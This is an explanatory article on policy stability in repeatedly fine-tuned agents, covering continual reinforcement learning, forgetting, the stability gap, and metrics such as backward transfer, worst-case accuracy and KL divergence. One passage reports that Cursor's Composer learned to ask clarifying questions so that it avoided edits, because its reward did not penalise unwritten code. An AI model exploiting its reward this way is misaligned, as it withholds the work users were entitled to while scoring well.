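# Policy stability in repeatedly fine-tuned agents: what it means, how it is measured and how it fails

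## What does it mean for a policy to stay stable while the agent keeps training?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Policy stability is how well further training preserves the behaviour and abilities that the agent should keep. Engineers now often retrain agents already in use when tasks, tools or users change. Each round of training alters the same neural network that produced the earlier behaviour, so a round that improves performance on new tasks can damage performance on earlier ones. Much of the research on this problem is called continual reinforcement learning. It covers game-playing programs, robots and, increasingly, agents that run on language models.

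### Agents, policies and training in rounds

Suppose a language model works as a software agent that can read files, edit code and run commands. Its operator first trains it to repair bugs in Python programs (task A), then some months later to write database queries (task B), and after that to release programs with a new command-line tool (task C).

At each step the agent is in some state, such as an open file and a failed test, and takes an action. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. After a failed test it might give 0.7 to reading the error log, 0.2 to editing the file at once and 0.1 to everything else. The environment (here the computer and the person using it) then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards still to come, with later ones counting for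 less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. If γ = 0.9 and the agent's only reward is 1, received on the third step when the repaired program passes its tests, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and transition probabilities (how likely each next state is). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the textbook version, none of these parts changes over time. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) note in their review of the field, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, that a finite MDP of this kind always has at least one policy that no other policy beats. An agent that has found such a policy can stop learning.

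Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a commercial case simple enough to follow in full. Cursor Tab suggests the next edit to a programmer, who accepts or rejects it. Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only when its chance p of acceptance is at least 25%. They can set the reward to 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion then earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. (The production reward is more complicated.)

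The training algorithm lets the policy act with some randomness and records the reward for each action. It then makes a gradient update, estimating how the average reward J would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters θ and adjusting them all slightly to increase J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size. This estimate works only for actions that came from the current policy, which is why the method is called on-policy training and why Cursor sends new versions of the model to users throughout the day.

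Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of step with a different target. Engineers supply example outputs, such as a thousand well-written database queries, and the updates make the policy more likely to produce them. Fine-tuning in general means training an existing network instead of starting from a blank one. Each period of fine-tuning is a round, and a saved copy of the policy is a checkpoint. Commercial language models go through many rounds. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of SFT, one or more stages of training on preferences or rewards, and successive revisions after release, in which each round is liable to erode what earlier ones established.

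### What changes in an environment, and how

An environment is non-stationary when some part of the MDP changes over time. Khetarpal and colleagues allow any part to do so. For the software agent, the main cases look like this:

- Dynamics: an update to a library makes the same command produce a different result.
- Rewards: the operator starts to penalise long patches that used to earn full marks.
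- Observations: the test runner prints the same errors in a new format.
- Tasks: database queries replace bug repair, which usually changes several of the above at once. The available actions may change too, if the operator adds a tool.

A change in observations alone can make an agent forget earlier tasks. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) built a benchmark in which every task is the same pole-balancing problem, with the same physics and rewards. Each task uses a different matrix to transform the four numbers that describe the state, without losing information. Agents that learned three such tasks in sequence still forgot the earlier ones.

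Changes also differ in timing. Between abrupt changes, like the library update, the rules stay fixed. In a gradual change, such as wear in a robot's joints, the changing quantity moves by at most C|t − t′| between times t and t′, for some constant C. Other changes recur. The walking robots simulated in *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) cross ground whose friction shifts periodically, and Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a taxi-driving agent that goes through morning rush hour, lunchtime and evening rush hour every day. If its updates suit only the current traffic, they make it drive worse during the rest of the day.

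Old behaviour is worth keeping largely because the situations that call for it may recur. If nobody will ask an agent to repair bugs again, forgetting how does little harm. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent must do well on everything it ever learned, since someone who played tennis as a child may be poor at it decades later. They would weight past situations by how likely they are to recur. That seems right in principle, though an operator usually has to guess those probabilities.

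### Why operators keep training

Many famous agents never had to stay stable during further training, because engineers trained them and froze them before they competed. One example is GT Sophy, which beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute its success partly to an accurate simulator and a decision problem that hardly varies from race to race. Apps that decide when to send a patient a health prompt have neither advantage, since patients differ and the technology changes within a few years.

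Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue against the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix". They name four sources of change after deployment. First, the agent's own actions alter its environment. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, for example, that driver's position changes the options for the next request. Second, dynamics shift for outside reasons such as seasons, ageing hardware and markets. Third, goals evolve as stakeholders and regulators change their minds. Fourth, new situations keep emerging, because no finite training period covers them all. Cursor Tab, for example, handles over 400 million requests a day, across codebases that no training set fully represents.

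Their argument requires that the best policy be out of practical reach and that the agent still receive a trustworthy reward after release. A checkers program that has solved the game fails the first condition because it has nothing left to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home may fail the second, since it may get too little feedback to learn from even when it has plenty left to learn.

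As evidence, Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft, where a matching system that learned from live results brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year, and Cursor Tab, where a newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures are good evidence that learning from users improves results, but weaker evidence that learning should never pause. Cursor, for example, compared a new model with its predecessor, which does not show whether constant updating works better than retraining every few weeks. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt and object mainly to leaving its timing to human engineers.

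Safety is the harder objection. Engineers can test a fixed policy at length and catalogue its failures, but every update makes some of that knowledge out of date. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also degrade unsafely as the world changes. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the risks of freezing a policy exceed the risks of updating it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a Cursor coding agent that gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. To limit the risk of updating, Cursor checks each candidate for significant regressions before releasing it to users.

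Many companies retrain their models from scratch on all the data, old and new, according to *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023), but this can take more than 10,000 GPU-days for a large model. Fine-tuning on the new data alone takes far less compute, but it can make the model worse on the old data. The paper cites a language model that was trained on news up to 2017 and then updated with news from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 10% on the new years but rose by 5% on all the earlier ones, so the updated model was worse overall when every year was weighted equally.

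### Three meanings of stability

After the software agent finishes its training round on task B, the question "Did its policy stay stable?" could mean any of three things.

Behavioural stability means that the policy acts much as it did before, at least where nobody wanted a change. Retention means that the agent still succeeds at earlier tasks, even if it does them differently. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang et al., 2025) uses "stability" to mean retention. Training stability means that performance does not swing or crash during training. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) quantifies it by the short-term spread of scores and the worst drops between consecutive evaluations, and *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) applies similar measures within individual training runs.

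(Control theory has yet another sense, in which a stable system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) sets that aside for learning agents and asks only that average reward not fall by more than a set margin from one window of episodes to the next.)

Each of the three kinds of stability can hold while the other two fail. For behavioural stability, suppose a bug repair takes 50 decisions, and the retrained agent makes 49 of them as before but no longer issues the command that saves the file. The new policy agrees with the old one 98% of the time but never completes a repair. If that one decision flips back and forth between checkpoints, success swings between 90% and zero while agreement never drops below 98%.

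Training can be smooth without the policy staying stable. If an agent starts with a 90% success rate on task A, bug repair, and loses half a percentage point at each of 100 successive checkpoints, it ends at 40%. No single drop looks alarming, and the score on task B may rise throughout, but the agent's actions on bug repair have changed along the way.

Pusch and colleagues observed that agents can retain an old task even when their performance on it drops during training. They ran four standard algorithms on sequences of three tasks. Whenever they added a new task, they kept training on all the earlier ones, with equal shares of data from each, and early in each task they evaluated the agents every 15 environment steps. With all four algorithms, performance on an old task fell sharply after at least one switch and then recovered, partly or completely. Where recovery is complete, the drop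 isn't visible in a score from the end of training. A recovered score also doesn't mean that the old behaviour has returned, since an agent can get back to 90% on bug repair with a different sequence of commands. The tasks in this experiment are tiny, but the drop is unlikely to be due to luck because each algorithm was run with 50 random seeds.

Behaviour can also keep changing while scores stay the same. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, tracked the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, in agents learning Atari games. Late in training, after performance had levelled off, a single update still changed that action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal, so many of the changes are unlikely to have been improvements.

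Which meaning of stability matters depends on how the agent is used. For a game-playing program, the score is almost all that matters. People who work alongside an agent also care how it works. Cursor's Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function did not penalize it for code it never wrote, and engineers had to change the reward to stop the rate of edits from collapsing. A brief crash during training may go unnoticed by a researcher, but it is an outage if that checkpoint goes to users.

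### The stability–plasticity dilemma

The easy way to guarantee behavioural stability is to stop training, because a frozen policy always gives the same action probabilities for the same input. But a frozen policy can fail when its environment changes. Behdin and colleagues show this with a toy problem they call the Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent must swing a rod upright while friction in the joint grows over 250,000 steps. One agent learns throughout, and every 30,000 steps the researchers freeze a copy of its policy and run it without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies match the learner once it has converged. On the rusting one, they begin to fail at a task they had mastered, because they never learned the larger torques that a stiff joint needs. The pattern held over 30 runs, though tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

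The opposite mistake is to let each new batch of data overwrite what the network has already learned. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes this problem in both brains and artificial networks. Learning requires plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to retain old knowledge, but too much plasticity causes constant forgetting, while too much stability prevents new learning. For the software agent, the conflict arises because tasks A, B and C share one set of parameters. An operator with unlimited resources could avoid this conflict by storing a separate policy for every task, so Pan and colleagues add a third requirement, scalability, which is the ability to learn many tasks with limited memory and computation.

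The field has no agreed metric for how well an agent balances these demands. Pan and colleagues say that no single number can summarise a method, and that most of the measures in use come from supervised learning and may not suit agents. Two papers can therefore both report a "stable" policy when one has compared actions and the other has compared final scores. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that the MDP, the search for an optimal policy, the expected sum of rewards and benchmarks made of separate episodes all work against the goals of continual learning, and that each reinforces the others. The standard practice is still to test the agent again on the earlier tasks after its last round of training.

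## How is the loss of earlier abilities measured?

Most measures of forgetting are simple calculations on a table of scores, which researchers produce by retesting an agent on its earlier tasks. Researchers differ over which scores to compare and how often to test, so the same agent can appear stable in one paper but not in another.

### The success matrix

Let a(i,j) be the agent's success rate on task j after training round i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced this matrix for image classifiers, and researchers who work on agents have since adopted it. Suppose the software agent trains on bug repair (A), then database queries (B), then software releases (C), and gets these scores:

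| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round A | 0.80 | | |
| After round B | 0.60 | 0.75 | |
| After round C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The empty cells would hold its scores on tasks that it has not trained on yet. With T tasks in all, the usual summaries are as follows. ("Accuracy" is a leftover from image classification and here means success rate.)

- Mean fine-tune accuracy: the average score on each task straight after its own round, (1/T) Σ a(j,j). Here it is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.90)/3 = 0.817.
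- Mean final accuracy: the average of the last row, (1/T) Σ a(T,j). Here it is (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.90)/3 = 0.75.
- Backward transfer: the average change on each earlier task between its own round and the end, 1/(T − 1) × Σ [a(T,j) − a(j,j)], summed over every task but the last. A and B both fell by 0.10, so it is −0.10. A positive value would mean that later training had helped.
- Forgetting: the average fall on the same tasks from their best earlier score, 1/(T − 1) × Σ [max a(i,j) − a(T,j)], where i runs over the rounds before the last. Here it is 0.10.
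- Mean task accuracy: the average of each column from the task's own round onwards, averaged again over the columns. A gives 0.70, B gives 0.70 and C gives 0.90, so it is 0.767.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer, and *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defined forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the three means together for models that reason about images.

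Of the five numbers, only mean task accuracy depends on the 0.60 that the agent scored on bug repair after round B. If the agent had stayed at 0.80 through round B and fallen to 0.70 in round C, mean task accuracy would be 0.789 and the other four numbers would be the same. The difference is large for anyone who used the agent to repair bugs between those two rounds, but mean task accuracy is not very sensitive to it. Each of the three bug repair scores has a weight of 1/9, while the single score for task C has a weight of 1/3. In a sequence of ten tasks, a fall from 0.80 to zero on the first task for one whole round would lower mean task accuracy by only 0.008, so it is safer to read the matrix itself.

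The first three summaries also contain only two separate pieces of information, because

mean final accuracy = mean fine-tune accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer.

In the example, 0.817 − (2/3) × 0.10 = 0.75. When a paper reports only two of the three quantities, this identity gives the third. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, for example, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the images rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the network ended with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes, it ended with 0.43 and −0.40. The mean fine-tune accuracy was therefore about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra training made the network much better at each new task but worse overall, and the final averages alone show only the second effect.

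Testing only on the newest task can be just as misleading. Luo and colleagues trained a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) on five reasoning tasks in sequence. They compared GSPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, with CPO, their own method, which limits changes to selected parameters. Accuracy on each task right after training on it averaged 70.1% with GSPO and 69.7% with CPO. After all five tasks, mean accuracy was 55.9% with GSPO and 67.3% with CPO, which works out to backward transfers of about −18 and −3 percentage points. These averages also hide differences between tasks. GSPO ended ahead on a puzzle task, by 83.3% to 78.5%, but far behind on navigation, by 43.2% to 73.7%.

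All these summaries count every task equally. If 70% of requests are for bug repair, 20% for queries and 10% for releases, the success rate users see after round C is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.71. This weighting follows the suggestion by Khetarpal and colleagues that situations should count according to how likely they are to recur.

### Forgetting compared with what?

Backward transfer compares an agent's final score on a task with its score right after the round of training on that task. Chaudhry and colleagues object that the agent may improve on the task later and then lose more than this comparison shows. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7 after the first round, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The loss is 0.2 by backward transfer and 0.3 by their forgetting measure, which compares the final score with the highest earlier one.

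The best earlier score seems the better baseline for an operator who can return to any earlier checkpoint. But the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so this baseline tends to overstate forgetting, a bias that backward transfer doesn't have. If an agent's true success rate stays at 0.80 and its operator tests it on 100 episodes after each of ten rounds, its best score will average about 0.86, and a typical eleventh test will seem to show a loss of 0.06.

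Papers also differ in how many tasks they average over. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns 20 tasks, such as hammering and closing a tap, with a million training steps for each. It computes forgetting from the score at the end of a task's own training, as backward transfer does with the opposite sign. However, it averages over all the tasks, including the last one, which the agent has had no chance to forget. By this formula, the software agent's forgetting is 0.067 instead of 0.10. The difference is only 5% with 20 tasks, but it matters for the short sequences that are common with language models.

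A language model also has abilities from before the first round of fine-tuning, and a matrix that starts with round A leaves them out. Luo and colleagues tested their models on eleven benchmarks outside the training sequence. The average score fell from 59.5% for the original model to 50.9% after five rounds of GSPO. To catch such losses, the operator has to add a row for the original model and columns for abilities that no round is meant to change.

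### Measuring the other half of the trade-off

A frozen agent has a forgetting score of zero, so the score means little without a measure of how well the agent learns. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed forward transfer, which uses the empty cells of the matrix. It is the average of a(j−1,j) − b(j), where a(j−1,j) is the score on a task just before training on it and b(j) is the score of an untrained network. If the software agent succeeds on 30% of database queries after learning only bug repair, and an untrained network succeeds on none, its forward transfer to database queries is 0.30. For an agent built on a language model, this overstates the effect of the bug-repair round, because the model could probably write some queries before any fine-tuning. The model's score before that round is a fairer baseline.

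Wołczyk and colleagues measure something different under the same name, namely how much faster the agent learns a task because of what it learned before. They average its success rate over the whole training period for the task (AUC, the area under the learning curve) and compare this with the average for an agent that learns the task from scratch (AUC_b):

forward transfer = (AUC − AUC_b)/(1 − AUC_b)

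If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or a fifth of the largest possible improvement. From experiments with pairs of tasks, they estimated that a method that retained everything useful should reach a forward transfer of at least 0.46 on their sequence. They found that many existing methods limited forgetting fairly well but reduced forward transfer in doing so.

Chaudhry and colleagues directly measure the loss of plasticity, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on the data from all tasks so far at once, then subtract the continual learner's score on the newest task from the reference model's. If a reference agent reaches 0.95 on releases and the software agent reaches 0.90, the software agent's intransigence on that task is 0.05. This is probably the cleanest of these measures of plasticity, but training the reference can take more compute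 than training the agent, and they allow an approximation when it takes too much.

### Test conditions

An agent that is told which task it faces has an easier job than one that must work it out. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns the ten digits two at a time. If the tester reveals that an image belongs to the last pair, the classifier only has to tell 8 from 9. Otherwise it must choose among all ten digits, including ones it never saw together in training. The robot arm in *Continual World* has the easier job because its network has a separate output layer for each task. A software agent has to infer the task from the user's request, so low forgetting on that benchmark may not carry over to software agents.

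A matrix also records just one order of tasks. Lai et al., in *The Lie of the Average*, studied image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. They argue that averaging over a few task orders misses the best and worst cases, and they found that models did better when tasks were more alike. Wołczyk and colleagues tried an alternative order and a longer sequence, and their conclusions held. This is limited reassurance, since ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. An operator cannot average over orders at all, because they have only the order in which the work arrived.

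### Dips between test points

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out in 2017 that researchers could add rows to the matrix by testing more than once per round, up to one row for every training example, which would turn each column into a learning curve. Most researchers kept testing once per task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply at the start of each new task and then recovered, usually in part. They named this drop and recovery the stability gap.

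To quantify it, they take the lowest score on each earlier task at any test since the agent learned it, and average these minimums over the earlier tasks. This is the average minimum accuracy, or min-ACC. Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) then combines it with the current score on the newest task k:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × a(newest task) + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

Suppose frequent tests during round C show the software agent's accuracy falling to 0.20 on bug repair and 0.30 on database queries before it recovers to its final scores. Its min-ACC is 0.25, and its worst-case accuracy is 0.90/3 + (2/3) × 0.25 = 0.467. Testing only at the end of each round would have given minimums of 0.60 and 0.65, and a worst-case accuracy of 0.717. Mean final accuracy is 0.75 under both testing schedules.

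Both measures require knowing when one task ends and the next begins. Windowed forgetting does not, so it is better suited to gradual change. It is the largest fall in score between any two tests within w consecutive tests, averaged over the test tasks. De Lange and colleagues use windows of 10 and 100 to catch both sudden and slow losses. If an agent loses half a percentage point at every checkpoint, the short window gives a loss of 4.5 points and the long one 49.5.

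De Lange and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, while replaying stored examples of the old ones. Its average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training was 32.9%. When they tested it after every update, min-ACC was 0.5%, which is worse than random guessing and means that at some point the classifier had lost almost every earlier task completely. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, min-ACC rose to 3.6%, because some of the deepest drops in accuracy fell between tests. Other standard methods for preventing forgetting had the same problem, and the drops grew as successive tasks became less alike.

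Kamath (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, argues that a dip can be harmful even if the agent recovers, because it greatly lowers worst-case performance, which matters in safety-critical uses, and may also reduce final accuracy. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker with some control over the training data could cause a dip on purpose. An operator who trains offline and releases only the final checkpoint of each round never exposes users to the dip, but an agent that learns while it works has to act with every intermediate policy.

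### The stability gap in agents

These models were classifiers, which learn from fixed sets of labelled images. Agents gather their own data by acting, and nobody had checked whether they also show a stability gap until Pusch and colleagues ran the pole-balancing experiment described earlier. Two of the four algorithms they tested, DQN and SAC-D, choose between pushing a cart left and right, while DDPG and SAC choose a continuous force. The matrices that distinguish the three tasks are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect the state without changing distances or angles and make the underlying problem no harder. The agent received three extra inputs identifying the current task.

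Pusch and colleagues first confirmed that each algorithm could learn all three tasks when it trained on them together. In the main experiment, the agent kept collecting fresh experience from every task introduced so far. For the first 30,000 steps of each task, they tested each agent on all three tasks every 15 steps, and every 250 steps after that. Each test score was the average return over 15 episodes. The researchers tuned the learning rates on ten random seeds, separate from the 50 in the main runs.

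Sharp drops appeared with all four algorithms, and they cannot be explained by the usual account of forgetting, which is that the agent no longer sees the old data.

Pusch and colleagues also ruled out some more mundane explanations for the drops. At every switch, they had emptied the stores of past experience and reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses recent gradients to set the size of each update. Either step might have disturbed learning, but the drops remained when they skipped both. The drops also remained when they reset the exploration settings at each switch, and when they averaged only the middle half of the runs, so a few very bad runs were not responsible.

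To find out whether the dip is an unavoidable part of learning the new task, the researchers tested networks at points along the straight line between the parameters reached at the end of successive tasks. For SAC and SAC-D, average performance on the first task stayed close to its endpoint level all along the line, even though it had dropped during training. A path without a large dip therefore existed for these two algorithms, but training did not follow it. For DQN and DDPG, performance also fell markedly along the line, so whether the dip is avoidable may depend on the algorithm. In either case, including every old task in the objective does not keep performance steady during training.

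The benchmark is deliberately simple, so the size of the drops is not a reliable forecast for larger agents. Such evidence is scarce because collecting it takes so much testing. The researchers ran 45 test episodes for every 15 steps of training, which is practical when an episode is a few seconds of simulated pole balancing but not when it is a software project.

### Losses inside an average

A success rate for a whole task is itself an average, and losses on some problems can hide behind gains on others. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, therefore track each prompt (a question or problem given to a language model) separately. Let m(q,t) be the probability that checkpoint t answers prompt q correctly in one attempt, and let m*(q,t) be the highest value that this probability has reached so far, counting the model before training. They define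 two averages over all the test prompts:

attained gain = average of m*(q,t) − m(q,0)

unrecovered loss = average of m*(q,t) − m(q,t)

Subtracting the loss from the gain cancels m* and leaves the net change in the average success rate.

For example, an agent's success probability might rise from 0.2 to 0.9 on one prompt and fall from 0.8 to 0.4 on another, with no checkpoints in between. Its average rises from 0.50 to 0.65, a net gain of 0.15. On the first prompt, it gains 0.7 and loses nothing. On the second, its best value is the initial 0.8, so it gains nothing and loses 0.4. Averaged over the two prompts, the attained gain is 0.35 and the unrecovered loss is 0.20.

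If both prompts belong to the same task, the success matrix does not show that loss, because the task's average only rose. In general, unrecovered loss is at least as large as the fall in the task's average from its peak, since different prompts can peak at different times. The hidden loss can be large. When Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the attained gain was 28.2 percentage points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5 points.

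Unrecovered loss leaves out anything that the agent lost and later regained. To capture that, Shen and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a prompt's success probability from each checkpoint to the next:

V(q) = Σ |m(q,t) − m(q,t−1)|

Shen and colleagues define a prompt's total variation, V(q), as the sum of the sizes of all rises and falls in the agent's probability of success on that prompt. (It is unrelated to the total variation distance between two policies, which compares their action probabilities.) If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.9, down to 0.3 and back to 0.9, then V(q) = 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.9, although the attained gain is 0.7 and the unrecovered loss is zero. A probability that only rises or only falls can change by at most 1 in total, so a value above 1 means that it has done both. Shen and colleagues also report the share of prompts on which they detected at least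 one improvement and no decline.

Tracking single prompts makes noise a more serious problem. Shen and colleagues show that their measures generalise an older score by Li and colleagues. That score is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the last one. Li and colleagues used the model's single most likely answer at each checkpoint, which leaves out the randomness of sampling. Suppose someone instead sampled one answer per prompt at each checkpoint from a model that never changes and has a 50% chance of answering any prompt correctly. After ten checkpoints, the model would seem to have forgotten about half the prompts. It would almost certainly have answered each one correctly at least once before the last checkpoint, where it would get about half of them wrong. Shen and colleagues reduce this error by sampling several answers to each prompt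 at each checkpoint.

### Swings during training

The measures so far ask what happened to particular abilities. Training stability concerns the whole curve of scores, and *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* offers three measures for a single training run. All but the last start from the change in score between each test and the next:

- Dispersion over time is the interquartile range of these changes (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) within a sliding window. Using changes instead of scores keeps steady improvement from counting as instability.
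- Short-term risk is the average of the worst few percent of the changes. In finance this kind of average goes by the name of conditional value at risk.
- Long-term risk is the same average taken over drawdowns, where a drawdown is the distance between the current score and the highest score so far.

If an agent's score falls from 90% to 40% in 100 equal steps, its dispersion is zero because every change is the same, and its short-term risk is half a percentage point. Its long-term risk, the average of its five worst drawdowns, is 49 points. An agent that alternates between 90% and 60% has a dispersion of 60 points, and its short-term and long-term risks are both 30 points. Only long-term risk detects the slow decline. It is also the only one of the three measures that depends on how often the researcher tests, so comparisons require the same interval between tests.

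Reliability was largely separate from performance. Across 30 runs per algorithm on simulated robots, SAC and TD3 reached similar median scores, but SAC was more reliable by every measure taken during training. On 60 Atari games, the Rainbow algorithm had clearly better median scores than IQN, but IQN was more reliable by many of the measures. The paper treats variation between episodes of a frozen policy separately. This distinction is useful because a tester can easily mistake such variation for a change in the agent.

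Published learning curves tend to hide the swings because they usually show a smoothed average over many runs. *For SALE* (2023) compares such an average with the raw curve of one TD3 run, and finds that large drops between nearby tests are common even in the last million of five million training steps. If ten runs each crash once from 90% to zero, at different times, their average never falls below 81%. The result of Pusch and colleagues is more striking because their dips are visible in the average over 50 runs, so the drops must have come at roughly the same time, just after the switch.

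### When a bad agent looks stable

An agent that fails every time has no dispersion and no drawdowns. The same weakness affects simpler measures of stability. Ororbia and Mali (2022), in *Active Predicting Coding*, propose relative stability, which is the average relative distance between the agent's smoothed return and its best return over the last K episodes:

RS = (1/K) Σ |(W̄_i − max W)/max W|

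W holds the returns of those episodes, W̄_i is the running average of the 100 returns up to episode i, and K is 100. If the best return is 90 and the running average stays at 75, RS is 15/90 = 0.17. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the older method HER scored 0.046 with an average return of 869, while Ororbia and Mali's own agent scored 0.088 with an average return of 5,758. Relative stability alone therefore ranks HER higher, even though its robot barely ran. Ororbia and Mali acknowledge this problem and recommend reporting the average return alongside RS.

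Another fault of the formula is that it divides by the best return, which can be close to zero. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target and returns are negative, a method with an average return of −7.6 got a relative stability of about 15, while one with an average of −61.7 got 2.1. The first method's value is probably so much higher because its best returns were close to zero.

*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the loss as the gap between an agent's best and average reward during training. Its method had the smallest gap in seven of ten environments. In the other three, the smallest gap belonged to a rival method that performed close to the minimum. In one of these, where a car must climb a hill, the rival's best reward was about −192 and its average about −199, so it had gained very little performance that it could lose.

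*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* recommends dividing each measure by the distance between the starting score and the 95th percentile of scores, so that a weak agent's small swings count for more. This correction suits training from scratch better than repeated fine-tuning. An agent that enters a round at 80% and leaves it at 85% has a range of about five points, so an ordinary five-point fluctuation would look like the loss of everything it had learned in that round.

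Another option is to measure the agent against a standard set outside the run. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) defines post-convergence instability as the percentage of episodes after convergence whose return falls below a threshold based on the best known policy for the task. A consistently poor agent cannot score well by this measure, but every value changes when someone finds a better policy. Operators who retrain an agent already in use can more conveniently set the threshold at the success rate of the checkpoint they are about to replace.

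## How is change in the policy itself measured?

An agent can keep the same success rate while acting differently, so researchers also compare its actions before and after fine-tuning. They run the old and new checkpoints on the same recorded states and calculate how far apart their action probabilities are. This requires no rewards or completed episodes and is less noisy than a success rate. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a test of 100 episodes has a standard error of four percentage points, whereas a checkpoint's action probabilities in a given state are almost the same each time they are computed.

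A policy's actions can change without its performance getting worse. Schaul and colleagues give the example of a game character that can go up and then left, or left and then up, and arrive at the same place. They use the term "null space" for all the policies that earn the same return as a given policy from every state. In many games this space is large, so a policy can change a lot without affecting the score. An operator therefore needs to measure both the change in actions and the change in score.

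### Total variation distance and KL divergence

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one set of action probabilities into another. In a state s, it is half the sum of the absolute changes over all actions:

TV(s) = ½ Σ |π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)|

Suppose that after a failed test, the software agent reads the error log with probability 0.7, edits the file at once with probability 0.2 and does something else with probability 0.1. Retraining changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. It is 0 when the two policies are identical in that state and 1 when they have no action in common.

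To get one number for the whole policy, researchers average TV(s) over a state distribution d, which sets how much each state counts. If the distance is 0.2 in half of the sampled states and zero in the rest, the average is 0.1.

KL divergence compares the ratios of the probabilities instead of their differences:

KL(old‖new) = Σ π_old(a|s) × ln[π_old(a|s)/π_new(a|s)]

For the failed test, KL(old‖new) is 0.097, and KL(new‖old), which swaps the two policies in the formula, is 0.109. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls the first the forward KL and the second the reverse KL.

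The two directions can differ much more than this. Suppose the old policy asked for confirmation before deleting a file with probability 0.1, and the new one asks with probability 0.0001. The forward KL is 0.60 and the reverse KL is 0.10. If the agent had instead acquired the habit, going from 0.0001 to 0.1, the two values would be swapped. Total variation is 0.10 in both cases. Forward KL is therefore better for detecting lost habits, and reverse KL for detecting new ones. Forward KL is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took.

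Neither total variation nor KL divergence shows whether the agent's most probable action has changed. If the probabilities of two actions go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), total variation is only 0.02 and KL is about 0.0008, but the most probable action has changed. If they go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), total variation is 0.39, but the most probable action is the same. An agent that always takes its most probable action is affected only by the first change, while an agent that samples its actions is affected mainly by the second.

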